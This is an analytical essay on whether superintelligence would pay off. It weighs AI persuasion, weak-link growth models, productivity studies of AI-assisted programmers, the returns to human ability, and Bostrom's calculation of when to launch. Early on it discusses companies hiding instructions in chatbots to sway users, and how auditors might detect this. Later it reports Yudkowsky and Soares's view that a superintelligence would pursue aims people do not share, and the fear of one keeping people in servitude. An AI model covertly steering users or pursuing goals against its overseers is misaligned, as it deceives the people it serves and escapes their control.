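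Working fast and running many copies could shorten the process. Leela played up to 12 of its Jerusalem games at once on a single graphics card. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Copies of it could also hold millions of conversations at once, but platforms can require proof of identity and people can decline to talk.

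A machine may not need to seize power if people hand it over. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. Such power stays borrowed only while people are able and willing to take it back, so this arrangement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position as long as users can tell when the advice has gone wrong.

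People competing against a superintelligence will often have AI too. If all sides have equally good systems, their advantages may cancel out, as with two equally persuasive campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the AI could still gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden instruction to a chatbot would be a weak way to use that influence, and independent auditors could look for one by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

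## What more intelligence is worth to an economy

When rival companies or campaigns use AI against each other, one side's gain is largely the other's loss. An economy as a whole gets richer only by producing more, and almost everything it produces takes several kinds of work. A block of flats, for example, needs drawings, a permit, concrete and a crew to pour it. If AI produced perfect drawings for free, the builder would save the architect's fee, but the number of flats built would still depend on permits, concrete and crews.

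Economists call such tasks weak links. Some call the idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although nearly every other part worked. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who published the 1995 growth model, sees the same pattern in computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as observing that a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

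### An economy with two tasks

The substitution formula for computing and thinking in AI research also applies to an economy. With two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half, it becomes:

Y = 2 / (1/X<sub>1</sub> + 1/X<sub>2</sub>)

Y is total output, and X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are how much of each task gets done. If both start at 1, output is 1. If AI does ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. If the first task becomes free and unlimited, 1/X<sub>1</sub> falls to zero and output reaches 2, so making one task free at most doubles output.

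The next table shows output, as a multiple of its starting level, for other values of σ.

| σ | First task grows tenfold | First task becomes unlimited | Both tasks grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | Unlimited | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | Unlimited | 10 |

When σ is high, people can replace more of the expensive task with the cheap one, as when they hold a video call instead of flying to a meeting. When AI improves both tasks equally, neither limits the gains from the other, so σ makes no difference.

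The extra benefit also shrinks quickly when σ is low. At σ = 0.5, once the first task has grown 100-fold, its share of spending has fallen from 50% to 1%, and doubling it again raises total output by only 0.5%. The economist William Baumol described how slowly improving work, such as nursing or teaching, takes up a growing share of spending, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards the growth rate of that work.

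### Free software and free office work

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the United States. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. If tasks that make up a share s of GDP become free and the amount of every other task stays the same, GDP rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Cognitive work, meaning anything someone could do remotely at a computer, makes up roughly a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by only 18% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

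These figures are probably too low, because making office work free would release millions of people, many of whom would move to tasks that still required human workers. If all the released workers and equipment were as productive in the remaining tasks as those already there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). The table shows output at σ = 0.5, as a multiple of its starting level.

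| Tasks that become free | Share of GDP | Other tasks stay the same | Workers and equipment move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| One of two equal tasks | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 20 | 400 |

At σ = 0.3, the gain from free cognitive work would be up to 78%, instead of 18%, if the workers it replaced were immediately as productive in other jobs as the people already doing them. The 78% figure is too high, since a lawyer would not start out as useful on a building site as a builder. Even a gain that large would happen only once, and would come from making a third of the economy's work cost nothing.

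### Bottlenecks in producing ideas

A one-off gain matters less if AI can also raise the rate at which people find new ideas. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the weak-link argument to research, where clinical trials are one example of a bottleneck. As Jones and Tonetti summarise the work, bottlenecks may limit how much automation speeds up growth, but growth can become explosive if AI does every task in producing both goods and ideas.

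Jones and Tonetti build on that work with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. When the shares of income going to workers and to owners of capital are steady, income per person grows at roughly:

g = h + x/(1 − σ)

Here h is how much people improve each year at the tasks they still do, and x is the percentage by which the set of tasks that need people shrinks each year. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the set shrank by about 1.7% a year. At σ = 0.3, this shrinkage adds about 2.5 percentage points to annual growth. If AI made the set shrink by 7% a year, it would add 10 points.

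In this formula, most of the gains come from machines taking over new tasks, and getting better at the same tasks adds little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment), even if machines had improved just as much at the tasks they already did. An AI that is slightly worse than a superintelligence but can do twice as many jobs could therefore be worth more.

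Economists have simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth is then 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income in the simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

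The first future shows that today's growth figures are of little use for predicting the distant future. Growth eventually explodes if AI can do every task, and slows to a low rate if 3% of tasks always need people, but the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti based the estimates on what they call a "heroic measurement", asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The gap between the two futures comes mainly from an assumption about how much research improves machines. In the long run, doubling research effort makes machines about 2.6 times as productive in the first future and ten times as productive in the second.

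Their results also change between versions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an early draft's forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth in 2040 as the fastest case, compared with 9.6% in the March draft.

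### The case for explosive growth

The opposing argument is that if no task needed a person, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how fast machines could build more machines. Research would speed growth further. If each doubling of the economy paid for discoveries that made machines 20% more productive, each doubling would take 17% less time than the one before. If the first took three years, output would become infinite after 18 years. Limits on land, energy and raw materials would prevent that, but perhaps only after many doublings.

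Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. If AI automates nearly everything, they think explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not. Regulation, a preference for things made by people, or a low elasticity of substitution (σ) could prevent it. Tom Davidson also argued in 2021 that explosive growth was possible.

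Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks exist, but argue that even if large parts of the economy stay unautomated, automating the rest would still bring a massive temporary gain. The formulas above support them if the automated part is large enough. At σ = 0.3, making 95% of the economy free would multiply output by between 3.6 and 72, depending on how easily workers and equipment could move. If this took 30 years, growth would average between 4% and 15% a year. Growth in the upper half of that range would be a large effect for the people living through it, even though it would slow afterwards.

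| Source | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | 9.6% growth in 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier than Jones considers | At least 30% growth by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI automates nearly every task | Explosive growth this century about as likely as not |
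| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Infinite growth within six years |

Both sides accept that a few tasks still done by humans can hold back a whole economy. They disagree about how soon AI will take over the last of these tasks, including physical ones, and about how much output can rise before then. Jones and Tonetti's formula applies to an AI confined to computers, while Erdil and Besiroglu's applies to a superintelligence that has capable robots and permission to use them.

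### From capability to adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why even a very capable AI might take decades to affect economic output. They describe four stages: developers improve what AI can do, companies turn the new abilities into products, people and firms learn to use those products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt to them. Each stage moves at its own speed, and a breakthrough in what AI can do does little to make organisations, laws and customs adapt faster.

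Their main precedent is electricity. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from putting a small motor on each machine, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Owners had to design these new buildings and train people to run them. The economic historian Paul David called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", a description Rinehart (2026) quotes in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. By David's figures, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920, some four decades after the first power stations opened.

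The AI Futures Project replies that the fastest adopters determine the pace. A hospital may spend ten years replacing its records system, but an AI company can use a new model on the day it is ready. This argument is strong for AI research, where a few companies do most of the work and adopt their own products first, but weaker for the economy as a whole. If the firms that produce a tenth of total output double their production and the rest do not change, total output rises by 10%. It rises further only if the fast firms expand or others copy them. A new software company can take its rivals' customers within months, but a new hospital needs a licence, a building and nurses.

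The delay could be shorter for AI than for electricity, because AI reaches users through computers they already own and can help redesign the work. Still, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that many firms have adopted AI but few use it deeply.

### What AI has done for programmers

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI first and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

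Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Other changes at the company could have caused some of that rise, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. This gave a more cautious estimate, a factor of 1.46.

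The company did not assign AI to people at random, so keen developers may have both used it more and worked harder. Two stricter methods gave estimates of only 14% and 18% for the average effect of adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and software reviewed most of the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring but does not show that the extra code was useful.

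*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured later stages of the work, closer to the customer, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active a year earlier, before AI tools were so common. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. "All tools" adds agents that write code alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

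| Stage of the work | Autocomplete only | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in code thus led to 30% more finished software. Some of the extra code is padding, because AI agents tend to write more lines than people do, but padding can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues fitted the weak-link formula to the autocomplete figures and estimated σ at 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 10% if people still did all the later stages at the same speed. But the bottleneck moves as AI improves, and agents have already passed that limit because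 they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests.

Software is valuable only if somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Overall, more new apps have been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be saving money.

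### The national statistics

The latest *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are volatile, and BLS had first estimated 3.6%. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, up from 2.1% in the first estimate (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Since late 2019, productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947.

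AI probably explains only part of the recent rise in US productivity growth. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco analysis showing that business productivity has grown 2.5% a year since early 2023, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. More investment and heavier use of workers and equipment account for 1.3 percentage points of the recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. They explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration, which leaves about 0.4 points for AI and everything else. Some of the investment is in data centres, so the AI boom can raise measured productivity before anyone uses AI effectively.

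Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the acceleration in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. Economists outside the Federal Reserve disagree about whether there is any effect. Feng (2026), in *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, who thinks AI may have added half a percentage point in total since 2019. Furman expects productivity to grow about 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no sign of an AI effect in the U.S. economy.

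Comparing industries is a better test, but the results are mixed. In the information sector, which includes software publishing and data centres, output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector had already averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, and it employs only 1.8% of workers. Syverson's *Understanding AI and productivity* finds that productivity growth has increased more in sectors that use more AI, but the link is weak enough to be chance. Productivity growth also increased a lot in retail, which uses little AI, and without retail the link would be more than twice as strong. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) finds a benefit from AI in its main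 model, but the benefit is less certain under other assumptions about timing.

### Worth little, or slow to arrive?

A small effect so far could mean that extra intelligence adds little to an economy whose other inputs stay the same, or that firms have not yet learned to use it. Syverson explains why the second possibility can be hard to see in the statistics, in a pattern that he and two colleagues call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the work around AI. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' wages but do not count the better organisation as output. Later the same 100 workers make 120 units, and productivity seems to jump. With earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade.

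This makes the delay explanation hard to refute, since its defenders can say after any disappointing year that the gains need more time. A reader of Syverson's essay also objects that electrification was not gradual. A factory gained almost nothing from electricity until its owner rebuilt it, and then gained a lot at once, so it may be wrong to look for a smooth curve. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions.

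| What to measure | If extra intelligence is worth little | If its use lags |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in sectors that use AI heavily, compared with others | The gap stays as it was before AI | The gap widens year by year |
| Firms that adopted AI early and reorganised | Their lead stops growing | Their lead grows with experience |
| Firms that have already reorganised and get a better model | Output barely changes | Output rises soon afterwards |
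| Finished software and its use | Both stay far behind the amount of code | Both catch up as AI takes on later stages |

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) recommends tracking the first of these. In July 2026 it found that productivity was growing faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, but that the differences between sectors had been fairly stable over time. That fits the first explanation better, although the paper notes that shallow use of AI could also account for it.

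Evidence from inside firms better supports a lag. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller estimate is statistically uncertain. This resembles the difference between a new factory designed for electricity and an old one fitted with an electric motor. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, while most have not yet used it on a large scale.

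The third test comes closest to measuring the marginal return to intelligence, and the two studies of programmers reached different results. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI tools rose around the times of major model launches. In the study by He and colleagues, developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of three launches. That comparison was imprecise, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last launch. A firm could settle the question for its own work by giving a better model to a random half of its teams and the old one to the rest, then counting the products customers use a year later instead of lines of code.

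## Whether the benefits need a superintelligence

A company can get more out of AI by switching to a better model or by running more copies of the one it has. If a million systems as good as today's experts could cure most diseases and make most goods cheap, one system far beyond any expert would add little. Enough well-coordinated copies could themselves count as a superintelligence by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. The dispute is about whether any single system has to think better than an expert to deliver these benefits.

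### Copying and practical knowledge

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI could bring huge productivity gains even if it never becomes much cleverer than a person. One reason is that AI workers can be copied. Anyone with enough money can add more of them by building data centres, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling. Smith compares this to being able to manufacture land in any city. Robots extend the advantage to physical work, and since their intelligence doesn't have to fit inside them, a data centre the size of a football field could steer a robot the size of an ant.

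Another reason is practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss does this, not even its own staff. The skill consists of many small tricks, and each employee knows different ones, often without realising it. Spies therefore have no blueprint to steal, and a rival could not learn the method by hiring a few former employees. China's rare-earth refiners have built up similar tricks over four decades.

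Smith suggests that a firm could record its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors. AI would then propose small changes to the process, learn from each trial and propose more. This requires handling a lot of data quickly, which computers do well, but not deep thought. Smith imagines firms improving their processes five times as fast as today. A process that normally gets 3% more productive each year would then be 4.4 times as productive after ten years, instead of 1.3 times.

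Smith doesn't name a factory that has done this. Recording the tricks also would not show which ones matter. Suppose a glass plant has 100 practices, and workers can carry out each practice in two ways. If the practices don't affect one another, engineers can test all of them in about 100 production runs by varying many at once. If the practices do affect one another, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, and finding a good one takes some insight into why the glass behaves as it does.

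### People with tools

If François Chollet is right that external tools give people most of a machine's advantages, then people already have access to much of what a superintelligence would offer. Smith makes an exception for "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for people to explain to one another.

Arvind Narayanan takes a position closer to Chollet's in a 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology. He says learning and tools, rather than biology, limit human performance in the vast majority of tasks. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone, and thinks the people can win. He calls the result "co-superintelligence" and compares AI to a crane, which does the heavy lifting while a person stays in control.

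People will win that race only if they add something to what the AI does alone. Suppose an AI gets 90% of decisions right, and a person checking its work corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. Together they are right 93% of the time. If the AI improves to 99% and the person's checking stays the same, together they are right only 97.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. People would then have to learn when to defer, as they already do in chess. They could still choose the goals, and Narayanan's argument is partly about that choice. He considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI is aligned (has the aims its makers intended). He expects preventing that future to require policy and politics.

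### What numbers cannot replace

The case for depth is that some discoveries need a single mind able to hold the whole problem. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing which of 100 known facts belong together. If the discovery needs three of them, there are 161,700 possible combinations, and a million workers each checking one per second would finish in less than a second. If it needs 20, there are about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and the same workers would need 17 million years. A mind that could see how all 100 facts relate might find the right 20 without trying the other combinations.

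Researchers usually divide problems into parts and invent concepts that combine many facts, rather than search so blindly. Narayanan suggests that a small working memory is partly an advantage because it forces people to find efficient concepts, and he doubts that AI has matched them at this. A larger memory therefore does not guarantee deeper understanding. But some problems may have no compact description, and a mind with a larger working memory could solve those where any number of experts would fail.

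Finding Smith's cloud laws would be a problem of this kind, so his argument supports depth more than he suggests. He treats an enormous working memory as a computer's advantage rather than as intelligence. But if that memory lets a system solve problems that whole research fields cannot, it counts towards superintelligence under most definitions.

Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, until one of them did so with Claude. This is some evidence that adding more experts is not enough to solve some problems. Claude's contribution may have come from depth, speed or wide reading, and the proof alone is not enough to tell which.

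### Returns to human ability

Data on people can show whether extra intelligence stops bringing more success within the human range. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later success at work. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to their scores (Linköping University, 2023). The researchers suspect that luck and family background matter more at the top. The study measured only cognitive skills and covered only Swedish men (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

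Neighbouring countries show a different pattern. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same comparison with Finnish records, using 336,000 men in the strictest version, and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. The top 1% of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of test scores, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Those men were only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th percentile of earnings. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. Cowen (2024), in *IQ matters more at the very top*, reports that a later study by Terviö and two colleagues, with more than 350,000 men in each country, found this faster rise in both Finland and Norway.

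The Swedish result is also less surprising than it looks, because luck affects pay and we should not expect the highest earners to be the most able people. If ability and earnings are linearly related with a correlation of 0.4, men at the 99th percentile of earnings will average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in ability. An average of one standard deviation is therefore not evidence that earnings stop rising with ability. The flat stretch is harder to explain, since the same linear relationship predicts that average ability will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean between the 90th and 99th percentiles of earnings.

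In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test whether ability in youth stops helping beyond some point, such as an IQ of 120. Most outcomes in work, education, health and social life either improved roughly in a straight line with ability or hardly changed with it. Ability accounted on average for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the type of outcome. Nearly all the departures from a straight line were too small to matter in practice.

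High ability may matter more in invention. Terviö cites Finnish patent data in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

On balance, this evidence counts against a ceiling within the human range, but we can infer little from it about minds far outside that range. The Swedish and Finnish armies sort scores into nine bands. The top band includes everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, or about one man in 25, so a good engineer and a John von Neumann would both fall in it. IQ scores rank people against one another, so an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning. Pay also partly rewards being better than rivals, which can make a small difference in ability look more valuable to society than it is. Everyone in these studies had one body, one career and a brain of much the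 same design, so the trend in their results could steepen or flatten beyond the range of the data.

### Bostrom's calculation

Even if greater depth brings large benefits, a superintelligence is worth building only if those benefits outweigh its dangers. Whether they do may depend on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

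In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence ends ageing and holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. An unsuccessful one kills everybody at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so any risk below 97% is worth taking.

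That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The first two rows of the table are Bostrom's own results, and the others come from applying the same method to different cases.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Success raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% |
| Success raises it only to 60 years | 33% |
| As in the first row, but each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
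| The same 3% discount, and the treatments take 20 years to arrive | 21% |
| As in the first row, but safe, narrower AI would end ageing in 20 years anyway | 38% |
| As in the first row, but failure is as bad as 1,400 years of life are good | 49% |

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. Waiting costs lives, because people keep dying at the present rate. The best delay, in years, is:

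t = (1/r) · ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m<sub>0</sub> (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, launching at once is best. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is eight months. With a 50% risk that falls at the same rate, the best delay is more than nine years. If the 50% risk halves every year, the best delay is less than four years, because research makes the launch safe sooner. If the risk hardly falls, waiting achieves little, and launching at once is best in the model unless the risk is extremely high.

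Bostrom's more detailed models often favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, when researchers can test the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects.

People alive today would choose different launch dates. With the 3% discount, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a risk of up to 76%, compared with 34% for someone who expects to live 60 more. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people.

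### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could solve nearly any medical problem, including ageing. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that if only AI can provide immortality, the case for gambling on AI follows trivially. In reply to another comment, Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In the paper he doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But a superintelligence's treatments would need trials too, and in his model death rates fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched. A 20-year wait for treatments lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 95% without the discount, and from 44% to 21% with it.

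In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to future generations and little to what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom does not discuss. Bostrom says in the online discussion that he does not endorse the view that ethics concerns only existing people. His 2003 work showed that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

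Failure in the model also means only the loss of the years people have left. Another participant in the discussion fears that a superintelligence could serve a powerful few and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk falls, as in the last row of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares consider catastrophe almost certain with anything like present methods. In their view, a superintelligence would have negative value for humanity, and making it more capable would not help because it would get better at achieving aims that people do not share.

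### Narrow systems instead

Developers could try to get most of the benefits from specialised systems. AlphaFold, for example, cannot make plans or hire people, so a fault in it is much less dangerous than a fault in a general agent. Other specialised systems could choose drug candidates, find early signs of disease or improve factories. If they delivered most of what people want from a superintelligence, waiting for a safer one would do much less harm. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than die in ten years at present rates.

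Specialised AI has its own dangers, and Bostrom mentions new biological weapons and swarms of autonomous drones. It may also be too narrow for the hardest problems. Ageing involves many interacting organs and processes, so a system able to end it might have to understand most of biology and plan long research programmes. Such a system would have much of the generality its developers had hoped to avoid. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, do not think ordinary experts are enough for every task. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through an eventual transition to superintelligence.

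### Solutions that nobody understands

Narayanan also argues that human understanding is central to the purpose of research, and that people would lose it if AI went straight from problem to answer. A drug can help a patient even if nobody knows why it works, but a mathematician who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true would learn little from a 17-million-line proof that only a computer can check.

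In reply to a similar worry, Bostrom says that AI could explain the world better than people can now, and that most people already depend on devices they do not understand. Narayanan expects new tools and jobs to help people understand AI's solutions. Deeper solutions could be harder to explain. If a superintelligence solves a problem using a pattern with no compact description, there may be no explanation short enough for a person to follow.
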